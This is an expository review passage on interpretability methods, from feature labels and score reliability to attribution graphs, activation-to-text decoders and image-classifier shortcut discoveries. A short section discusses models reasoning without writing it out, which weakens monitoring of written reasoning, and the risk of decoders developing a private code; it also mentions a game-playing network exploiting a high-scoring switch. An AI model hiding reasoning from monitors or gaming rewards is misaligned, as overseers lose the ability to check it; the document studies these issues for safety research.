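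They tried two ways of describing features by their effects. The cheaper one, VocabProj, uses the matrix W_U with which the model converts its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It applies this matrix directly to the feature's direction v:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest entries of w are the tokens that the feature would promote if no later layer changed its contribution. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text at all. The other method, TokenChange, holds the feature at a high activation while the model reads 32 random snippets, and records which tokens' scores change most. It costs more, but it includes whatever the later layers do. In both cases, an explainer turns the resulting list of tokens into a description.

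Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two tests to compare these descriptions with ordinary ones, which are based on the passages that activate a feature most. In the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model that contains it continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and they did the same with two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

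The ordinary descriptions did better on the input test, while those from VocabProj did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.6 percent of the ordinary descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71.2 percent of those from VocabProj. For one group of SAE features in Gemma-2, a small Google model, 56.5 percent of the VocabProj descriptions passed the output test, compared with 49.2 percent of the ordinary ones. Some gaps in the other models were larger, at 15 to 30 percent. Descriptions that combined the methods generally did best on both tests.

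These tests are lenient. A description passes the input test even if its five sentences activate the feature only slightly more than the others do, and about half of the ordinary descriptions in Gemma-2 failed a three-way choice. The right description depends on its use, because people need to know a feature's inputs to tell when it is active, but need to know its effects to change what the model writes. Descriptions of effects also helped the researchers find text that activates some "dead" features, for which earlier searches had found none.

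### How far the scores can be trusted

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a score that measures what a network has learned should drop when random weights replace the trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using several randomized versions of each model. One version replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. Another kept the trained matrices that convert tokens to and from activations and randomized the rest. A third was the model just before training.

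The researchers trained SAEs on every version, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had a Llama model with 70 billion weights write and score the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. As a control, they ran the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token, so no word had a consistent representation. The control scored near chance, but in the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and earlier work on a one-layer model also found a clear difference.

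The descriptions of features in random networks can be accurate. Every occurrence of the word "dog" enters a network as the same vector, and layers of random weights can preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find a "dog" direction. "The word 'dog'" then accurately describes a feature that training did not create. So a good score is evidence that the description fits the feature, but not that the network learned the feature or uses it.

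Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the features themselves. They measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is token i's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it would if later layers represented more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low. The researchers are careful to call this only a rough sign of abstractness.

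van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether the same feature gets the same score twice. They studied SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 active features per experiment, and varied four things that should ideally make little difference: the collection of text, the random draw of example passages from it, the explainer model, and the wording of the description. For comparison, they also varied the type of SAE, which is what researchers often use these scores to judge.

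For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. The type of SAE mattered most for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11 percent and the choice of text for 50 percent.

They summarized the reliability of each score as the share of its variance that comes from stable differences between features:

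ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

If the features' stable scores have a variance of 1, and repeated scores of the same feature have a variance of 3, the ICC is 0.25. Van der Ben and colleagues consider an ICC of 0.75 or more good. When they redrew the example passages, the ICC for detection was only 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B, and the ICC for simulation was around zero on both. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores in one draw were hardly more likely than any others to be in the top ten in the next.

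Rewording the descriptions did much less harm. Simulation had an ICC of 0.86 on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on Apertus-8B after the rewording, and detection did about as well. Fuzzing reached only 0.24 and 0.27, which suggests that its scores depend partly on phrasing.

The effect of changing the collection of text is harder to interpret, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the top features also changed between the Pile and C4, and a feature's subject matter can't easily explain that, because both are general collections of largely web text.

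Heap and colleagues relied mainly on the least reliable score, but they compared averages over many features, and averages moved far less than individual scores in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments. Mean detection on Pythia-160M, for example, stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four collections of text. The unreliability of individual scores matters most for arguments based on the label of one feature chosen for its high score.

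Researchers can also test a label by using it in a practical task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used ordinary neurons instead of SAE features. They chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and the passages that activate them most, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Amplifying the neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Successful detection is better evidence for a label than a good rating from another language model, because the correct answers in the detection task don't depend on the label.

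Their success also fits a wider reassessment of neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who also worked on *Zoom In*, now thinks that its famous examples of neurons with unrelated meanings were misread.

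On this view, much of what makes a neuron's activations seem unrelated comes from how the neuron changed during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata concedes that the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations one examines and on what counts as a single job. The definition of a single job seems especially generous here, since a reader who saw only the final neuron might reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two.

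### Attributing an answer to words and sentences

The attribution methods for images need little change when a language model's answer is a single token. The model represents each input token as a list of numbers. A gradient method scores every number, and adding up the scores for one token gives that token's contribution to the answer.

For language models too, the explanation depends on which output is chosen. Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", an investigator could explain the score of "Austin" alone or its lead over "Houston". If the word "Dallas" raises the scores of both Texan cities about equally, it may contribute a lot to the score of "Austin" but little to the lead over "Houston".

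Longer answers require a score for the whole text. The usual choice is its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A black-box method can then delete a sentence s from the prompt and measure the drop:

score(s) = log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | prompt without s)

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Marie moved to Lyon in 2019", and the model answers "Lyon" when asked where Marie lives. If deleting the sentence lowers the probability of that answer from 0.9 to 0.03, the sentence scores ln(0.9/0.03), or about 3.4. But if the prompt also mentions Marie's flat in Lyon, deleting either sentence alone may barely change the probability, giving both a score near 0. Occlusion has the same problem when an image shows both of a dog's ears, because covering only one may barely change the model's output.

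Shapley values can divide the credit between the two sentences, and they take much less computation with sentences than with tokens. A prompt of 12 sentences has 4,096 combinations, whereas one of 200 tokens has about 10⁶⁰. Deleting a whole sentence also usually leaves readable text, although the model may guess the missing fact or ask for it.

The formula requires the probability of a given answer, which some providers do not share. Without it, an investigator has to collect several answers to each altered prompt and compare them with the original answer, which takes more queries and gives a rougher score.

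Many models now write out intermediate steps before answering, which also makes it harder to attribute the answer to parts of the prompt. Given the prompt "A box holds 4 pencils. Anna has 3 boxes. She gives away 2 pencils.", a model might write "12 pencils in total" and then "10". The 10 depends directly on the 12 and on the last sentence of the prompt. An attribution method that measures only direct influence could give the first two sentences almost no weight, even though the 12 came from them.

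A method called CAGE deals with this by building a graph in which each generated step receives influence from the prompt and from the steps before it. The influences on each step add up to 1, and CAGE multiplies them along every path back to the prompt. Suppose the step "12 pencils in total" has an influence of 0.6 on the answer and the last sentence of the prompt has an influence of 0.4, while each of the first two sentences has an influence of 0.5 on the step. The three prompt sentences then get scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. These scores are only as good as the individual influences. Because the influences are shares of 1, a sentence that made the answer less likely can't get a negative score.

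### Tracing an answer through internal features

The pencil graph connects pieces of text and doesn't include anything that happens inside the model. Researchers at Anthropic built graphs of the internal steps as well. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the technique, attribution graphs, in *Circuit Tracing*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Train a set of sparse features that reproduces the output of the model's layers of neurons. This replacement, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles an SAE, but it imitates what the layers do to their input instead of just rewriting one layer's activations.
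2. Run the prompt, and hold fixed the pattern that determines which tokens exchange information. The effect of one feature on another then becomes a simple multiplication of the first feature's activation by a constant weight.
3. Record these effects as the connections of a graph that runs from the prompt's tokens to the answer, and add "error" nodes for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce.
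4. Remove the weak connections, label the remaining features and group similar ones.
5. Test the result by suppressing or amplifying features in the original model.

For the prompt about Dallas, the graph contains features for Texas, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A "Texas" feature with an activation of 5 might get 3 of that from a "Dallas" feature, 1.5 from a "state" feature and 0.5 from an error node. The Texas features raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model output "Sacramento".

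An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, but reading it requires knowing what each feature represents in general, so the weaknesses of feature labels affect it too. The graph also describes the replacement model more directly than the original. The largest replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The error nodes and the tests on the original model are meant to limit the effect of this mismatch. The method does not require access to Anthropic's models; for example, Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained transcoders for the open model GPT-2 Small to replicate the method on a simple mechanism.

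Shapley values are another way to divide an answer among features, but the number of combinations is again the obstacle. The SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained use 32 features at each token, which already gives about 4.3 billion combinations for a single token, so any practical version has to sample them.

### Turning activations into text

All of these methods leave people with scores or graphs to interpret. Some newer tools try to translate a model's activations straight into words.

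The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix to a layer's activations, as VocabProj does to a feature's direction. This gives a list of tokens that the activations seem to promote. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first estimates how the layer's activations affect later ones by averaging gradients over many positions in text. Some of those gradients are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into clusters, fit a separate average to each, and largely discard the clusters that give poor results. They report that the new version more reliably reveals the intermediate values in a model's reasoning, but present this as an early result. Lenses take little compute, but a list of tokens can't express an idea like "the user probably wants the short version".

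*LatentQA* describes a more flexible approach, in which one language model, the decoder, learns to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Its training examples pair activations with questions that researchers can already answer. For example, they might instruct a model to speak like a pirate, record its activations, and train the decoder to answer "How will the model speak?" from the activations alone. Karvonen and colleagues call such decoders activation oracles. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that their main limitation is that researchers can train them only on facts they have some way of knowing, but most want to use them where they don't know the answer.

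Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs no such answers. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it. The reconstructor reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for making the error

‖h − AR(z)‖²

small, where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. Anthropic gives the reasoning in its plain-language account: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check the text directly, but a text from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of its information.

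This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable, so in principle the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by first training both models on ordinary summaries of text and by penalizing the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The reconstructions captured 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations after the training on summaries, and 60 to 80 percent after full training.

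The explanations still contain invented details. When a passage mentions a historical dynasty, the NLA may name a particular king who does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the explanations for repeated themes. This is sensible, but it means giving the least trust to the details that make the explanations so pleasant to read.

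The researchers also tested whether an explanation describes something that affects what the model writes. Earlier research had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it started the next line. The NLA's explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the same point also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in that explanation to a mouse, and "habit" and "carrots" to "house" and "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. When this change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

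The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Still, a change based on a false account of the activation would have been unlikely to produce the intended rhyme at all.

Tools like these don't fit neatly into either category, explaining a part of the network or explaining one output. An NLA's text is example-specific because it applies to one activation on one input. But it describes what a layer represents at that moment, including things the model may never act on, rather than how much each word of the input contributed to an answer. An oracle can answer either kind of question.

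The distinction between white-box and black-box methods also becomes less informative. Activation-to-text tools are white-box because they use the model's activations, but the verbalizer that turns those activations into text is itself a large network that nobody can follow step by step. Investigators have to judge it by its outputs, as they would any black box.

Anthropic nevertheless increasingly relies on such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and towards safety work that could produce benefits within about 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable.

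Interpreting language models is urgent partly because they leave some of their reasoning unwritten. Investigators without access to a model's internals can monitor it by reading its answers and written reasoning, but this works only if the important thinking appears there. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

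Anthropic already uses monitors based on activation-to-text tools on its production models, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement carries some weight because the team built several of the tools and has good reason to hope they work.

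## What the methods have found when used together

Each kind of explanation leaves out something the other provides, so researchers studying image classifiers combined the two. Attribution graphs later did the same for language models.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what a heatmap leaves out. A network estimated the ages of three people from photographs, and all three heatmaps highlighted the eyes. But the estimate for a young child relied on units that responded to large irises and round eyes, while the estimate for someone the network judged to be over 60 relied on units that responded to heavy wrinkles around the eyes. Feature visualizations alone could show that the network has units for round eyes and for wrinkles, but not which of these affected the estimate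 for a particular face.

### Attributing a decision to units with pictures

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combined the methods in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They used GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1. Their procedure for one photograph is roughly as follows:

1. Record the activation of every channel at every position in one layer.
2. Attach to each channel a synthesized image of what it responds to.
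3. Estimate how much each channel contributed to a class score.
4. Show the pictures of the channels that contributed most, with a heatmap of where each one was active.

The third step is gradient times input, applied to activations instead of pixels. The contribution of channel k to class c is

Σ aₖ·(∂z_c/∂aₖ) over all positions

where aₖ is the channel's activation at a position and z_c is the class's logit. Adding up over channels at one position, instead of over positions for one channel, gives an ordinary heatmap.

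One photograph in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" shows a puppy and a kitten, and the aim is to find what supports the labels "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". Suppose a channel has activations of 3 and 1 at two positions on the puppy's ear. If its gradient at both positions is 0.5 for "Labrador retriever" and −0.2 for "tiger cat", the channel adds 2 to the first score and subtracts 0.8 from the second. In a blog post with the same title, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) illustrate what feature visualization adds by contrasting "neuron 538 fired a little bit" with "the floppy ear detector fired". The viewer can then see that the network detected a floppy ear, where it did so, and that this raised the score for "Labrador retriever".

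The article uses pictures rather than words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to different levels of droopiness, ear lengths and surroundings. But a layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons, too many to look at, so the researchers also grouped neurons that were active together on a photograph. These groups are easier to take in, but each new photograph needs its own set.

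*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls these displays speculative. They depend on a unit's picture being right for the photograph in question and on the attribution being reliable. The article considers attribution between neighbouring layers reliable because the relationship between them is almost linear, but it is less certain about attribution over longer distances. It does not test the explanation by covering the puppy's ears or suppressing the detector, so the puppy example illustrates a combined explanation well but is weak evidence that this one is correct.

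Achtibat and colleagues later built a similar combination on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). During the backward pass, they let relevance flow through only one chosen channel in a layer, which gives that channel its own heatmap. To show what the channel responds to, they collect the photographs in which it contributed most to an output, because they found that a channel can activate strongly on a photograph without contributing much to the output.

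They applied this to a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head, with its black eye and red stripe. The separate heatmaps showed that a channel for dotted texture, active on the body, had contributed most, and that the "red spot" channel had also responded to some red in the tail. The channel names are the researchers' own interpretations of the example photographs.

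### The whale and the baseball

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied which combinations of channels InceptionV1 commonly uses and which classes those combinations support. They ran a million training photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each. An algorithm placed these lists of activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and synthesized an image for each average. They also used attribution to label each cell with the class it supported most.

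Researchers compared two classes by arranging the images according to how much more they supported one class than the other. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed a detector that seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale might make the network classify it as a shark. When they pasted in a small baseball, the network's top answer became "great white shark", and with a larger one it became "baseball". Another comparison suggested that the network recognized a scuba diver's air tanks with a detector it also used for steam locomotives.

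The researchers then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches produced the predicted class in about two in five photographs, or one in two when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise, to check that the pasted objects were not just hiding evidence for the original class.

This is much better evidence than a convincing picture, because the prediction could have failed. The test needs only the network's outputs, but someone with only the outputs would have had little reason to try a baseball. The atlas also suggested that adding noodles would change the label from "frying pan" to "wok", but someone could have guessed that from the photographs people take of woks.

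### The horse and the copyright tag

The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag is probably the best-known find in this literature. It was a Fisher vector classifier, though people often cite it as an example of a neural network's mistake. Fisher vector classifiers are an older kind of model that summarizes small patches of an image with statistics and feeds them to a linear classifier. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) extended LRP to this model to compare it with a neural network. Both did well on the horse photographs in a standard dataset, Pascal VOC 2007, with average precision of 80 and 82 percent, scores too close to suggest that they worked differently.

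The researchers used heatmaps to see which parts of the photographs each model relied on. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horses, but the other model's highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. Averaging many heatmaps showed the same pattern. About a fifth of the dataset's horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently no one had noticed for years.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes how editing photographs confirmed this. When the tag was removed from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When the tag was added to a photograph of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified the car as a horse. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to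 do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.

Their own contribution was a way to find such shortcuts without reading every heatmap. The method, SpRAy, computes a heatmap for every photograph in a class, shrinks them to the same small size and links each one to those most like it. It records the links in a matrix W, where an entry is 1 if two heatmaps are linked and 0 if they are not. It then calculates

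L = D − W

where D is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. For example, four heatmaps that form two linked pairs give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually overlap a little, so researchers look for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs for the Fisher vector classifier. The classifier relied on a horse and rider in one group, hurdles in another, and a copyright tag in the other two, one of portrait-format photographs and one of landscape-format. The researchers already knew about the tag, so this tested whether SpRAy could find it. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with newer software in *Software for dataset-wide XAI* and again found the tags in small groups away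 from the main one.

SpRAy's new discovery was in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded rectangular photographs by repeating their edge pixels. This usually added plain blue strips to photographs of aeroplanes. One group of heatmaps was brightest on these strips. People had missed this pattern when they looked through the heatmaps on their own.

To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried five other ways of making the photographs square. All five lowered the average "aeroplane" score, random noise at the edges the most and sky-blue strips the least. Sky-blue strips also raised the score of photographs that contained no aeroplane. These tests leave little doubt that the network used the strips, though it also relied on the aeroplanes.

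Heatmaps also helped the researchers understand a neural network that had learned to play a pinball video game. The heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. When the researchers watched the corresponding games, they saw that the network was instead nudging the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a high-scoring switch.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

All these findings depended on a person noticing something odd and thinking of a test. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated both steps with SAIA, a program built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA receives a vision model and a target such as "teacher", and tries to find what else in an image the model relies on to recognize the target, using only the model's scores.

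SAIA starts with a guess, such as that the model gives teachers higher scores when they are in classrooms. It writes code to generate or edit images that differ in this way, reads the model's scores and revises the guess. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model describes new images with and without the suspected attribute, and an image generator creates them from the descriptions. If the model's scores for the two sets of images are too close, SAIA looks at the exceptions and starts another round. In one case, it changed its explanation of what raised a model's score for teddy bears from "educational settings" to a child interacting with the bear. Most runs end after two to four rounds.

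The program found that the image-text model CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognize scientists. It also found that a version of YOLOv8 that detects objects for self-driving cars relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. In each case, the scores were higher for generated images with the attribute than for those without it. This supports the explanations, but an image generator may change other things in the image when it adds or removes a crosswalk. Tests on edited street photographs would be more convincing, especially for a claim about road safety.

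Li and colleagues also tested SAIA on 130 models in which they had planted a reliance. When the reliance was strong, a judge model rated SAIA's descriptions above those of simpler methods about 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Models with two planted reliances were a harder test. When a model required both attributes to be present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in 80 percent of cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20 percent, probably because it stopped after finding one. There were only five models of each type, so these percentages are rough.

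### Which approach suits which task

When debugging a single error, an attribution for the misclassified input is the natural place to start, because most of the network's units have nothing to do with the mistake. If the attribution highlights a region that contains several possible causes, attributing the output to internal units and looking at visualizations of those units can narrow down the causes. The last step should be to change the suspected cause and run the network again. Someone without access to the network's internals can use occlusion for the first step and edited images for the last.

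**Finding a systematic shortcut** requires evidence from many inputs. Anders and colleagues say that general explanations of a model usually can't identify individual defects, while reading heatmaps one by one takes too much work. The atlas is a partial exception to the first point, since it did reveal specific mistakes by the model. Clustering heatmaps worked well for the tags and the blue strips, which appear in roughly the same place in many photographs. It would probably work less well for a shortcut such as fur colour, which can be anywhere in the image and can overlap with the object itself. SAIA can look for colours and materials, but only those that its language model proposes and its image generator can draw.

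A person affected by a decision needs an explanation of their own case, so an atlas or a set of unit pictures is of little use to them. Achtibat and colleagues report that their combined explanations had advantages over ordinary heatmaps in a user study, which makes sense when the question is what the network detected in a photograph. But a rejected loan applicant may find a counterfactual explanation more useful. None of the discoveries described here came from explaining a decision to someone it affected, so they offer little guidance on how to do it.

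Researchers who want to know how a network organizes what it has learned can start with feature visualization, without choosing a decision to explain. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, for example, Carter and colleagues found separate regions of an activation atlas for sand and water, both of which supported the class "sandbar". In a later layer, the two regions had merged. Attribution still helped, because it connected the pictures in the atlas to the class.

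### The searches that found nothing

These cases show that the methods can find real mistakes, but not how often they do. A team that reads hundreds of heatmaps and notices nothing unusual has little to publish. It also can't easily tell whether the network has no shortcuts or the heatmaps failed to reveal them. The blue strips are a rare documented case of a miss, and we know about it only because a later method found them.

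Carter and colleagues are more open than most about this problem. They acknowledge that some comparisons between classes reveal no useful patch and that they tested only one network, but they don't report how many comparisons they examined. A few striking mistakes would be impressive if they came from ten comparisons, but would suggest that the atlas is a slow way to find mistakes if they came from a thousand.

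There are also fewer separate finds than papers reporting them. The 2015, 2019 and 2026 papers on the copyright tag all concern one flaw in one dataset. Planted reliances like those of Li and colleagues are better evidence of success rates, because the researchers know how many there were to find and have to count the ones the method missed.

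## Does a feature's picture show how the unit behaves on ordinary images?

Calling a unit a "floppy ear detector" helps explain a network's response to a photograph only if the unit responds to floppy ears in photographs, not just in the synthesized picture used to name it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes* and concluded that it fails for most of the network.

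### Two routes to the same output

Photographs of cats share features such as paws and whiskers, so they should activate many of the same units on the way to the "cat" output. If a synthesized picture shows what the "cat" output normally responds to, it should activate those units too. Geirhos and colleagues studied class outputs because we know what these are supposed to detect, which is not true of hidden units. They chose 10 classes at random from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and synthesized 10 images per class with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In each layer, they compared the activations that different images produced, using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank their entries.

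Any two images have something in common, so they rescaled the correlations:

similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between a class's visualizations and its photographs, s_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average correlation between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in one layer, two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, and a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.20. A "cat" visualization that correlates with cat photographs at 0.21 then scores 0.1, so in this layer it is hardly more similar to cat photographs than an aeroplane photograph is.

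In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to zero, meaning they resembled photographs of their own class about as little as photographs of other classes did. Similarity rose in the last third, as expected for images optimized to activate the final output.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization could differ from photographs in colour and fine texture, which would lower the scores in early layers. But the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects, which these pictures are supposed to show.

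A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed simply because they look unlike the training data. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the network's activations were for photographs from two other collections. One of these, NINCO, contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object still had more similar activations than a visualization and a photograph of its class did. So unfamiliar subject matter does not explain the result, although the visualizations may be much less like the training data than any photograph is.

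This is good evidence that these pictures activate the class outputs by an unusual route, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". The test covered ten outputs of one network and one visualization recipe, and it left out hidden units, the ones researchers name after their pictures. It also compared activations position by position, so some of the mismatch could come from layout. Photographs tend to have one main object near the centre, whereas a visualization may repeat the same part all over the image.

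A picture can also pass the test and still mislead. Suppose a unit responds to grass, but its visualization shows a realistic cow standing on grass. The network would process the picture much like a photograph of a cow, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) tries to fix the problem by starting the search from a real photograph x₀ instead of noise. The program maximizes

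a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where a(x) is the unit's activation and h(x) is the list of activations in an early layer. The penalty keeps the network's processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph.

The resulting class images passed a version of the test that Geirhos and colleagues introduced. The images' hidden activations correlated more strongly with those of photographs of the class than the photographs' activations correlated with each other. This is partly because the method starts with a photograph and penalizes changes to hidden activations. But the result shows that gradient ascent can produce images that the network processes fairly normally.

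These images explain why a unit responds to one photograph, so they are less general than feature visualizations. But they can help explain a network's mistakes. When the program exaggerated the "truck" in a misclassified photograph of a barber shop, the image suggested that the network had taken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck.

The program can also add features that the network did not detect in the photograph. Starting from a photograph of an iguana, it produced school-bus features, although the photograph had strongly inhibited the "school bus" output. *Feature Accentuation* therefore uses a heatmap to hide changes in areas that did not contribute to the unit's original response.

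### What a maximum leaves open

Even a natural-looking visualization shows only which input activates a unit most. Suppose two units each take a single input x between 0 and 1, and one outputs x while the other outputs x²⁰. Both outputs are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so the units have identical visualizations. But at 0.8, the first unit outputs 0.8 and the second outputs about 0.01. We can't tell from the visualization whether an input of 0.8 activates the unit strongly or hardly at all.

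Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that an investigator knows exactly which inputs produce a unit's maximum and minimum activation, and what both values are. A real investigator may know less, because a search may find only a local peak. The investigator then tries to predict the unit's activation on a new input, either exactly, approximately, or only as closer to the maximum or the minimum.

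Guessing the midpoint of the range is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that, for many kinds of function, no way of using the visualization can guarantee a smaller error. Suppose the minimum is at 0 and the maximum at 1. One function stays at the minimum until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to the maximum. Another rises to the maximum by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5, one function is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so any prediction must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

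This result applies to neural networks in general, and even to functions that only rise or only fall. Convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points, are slightly more constrained, but the unavoidable error is still at least a quarter of the range, and the investigator still can't reliably tell which extreme a new activation is closer to.

Of the kinds of function that Geirhos and colleagues examined, only two escape completely:

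- constant functions
- straight-line functions of a single input

Lipschitz functions, which have a known limit on how fast they can change, are a partial exception. If the limit is low enough, the investigator can tell whether a new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Even for linear functions of several inputs, a visualization can show which inputs should be high or low without showing how much each one matters. For example, if x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, the functions 0.9·x1 + 0.1·(1 − x2) and 0.1·x1 + 0.9·(1 − x2) both peak at (1, 0) and are lowest at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a penalty to the search might solve the problem for functions this simple, since the best image could then reflect the sizes of the weights.

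The theorem also applies to photographs that strongly activate a unit. Five such photographs do not determine how the unit responds to other photographs.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found similar freedom in a real network, a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The experiment used 12 class outputs and 10 strongly activating photographs for each. Starting from each photograph, a search produced two images. One looked very different but activated the output just as strongly, and the other stayed fairly close to the photograph but suppressed the output. A strongly activating image therefore doesn't determine how the unit responds even to similar images. But these images were also synthesized, so they don't show how often the same thing happens with ordinary photographs.

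### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem proves that a misleading counterpart exists for almost any function, but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They say that estimating how often networks learn such functions would require solving some very large open problems in learning theory.

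The theorem also doesn't rule out that people can predict units' behavior correctly, since their assumptions may happen to suit the units that training produces. But nobody knows in advance which units those assumptions suit.

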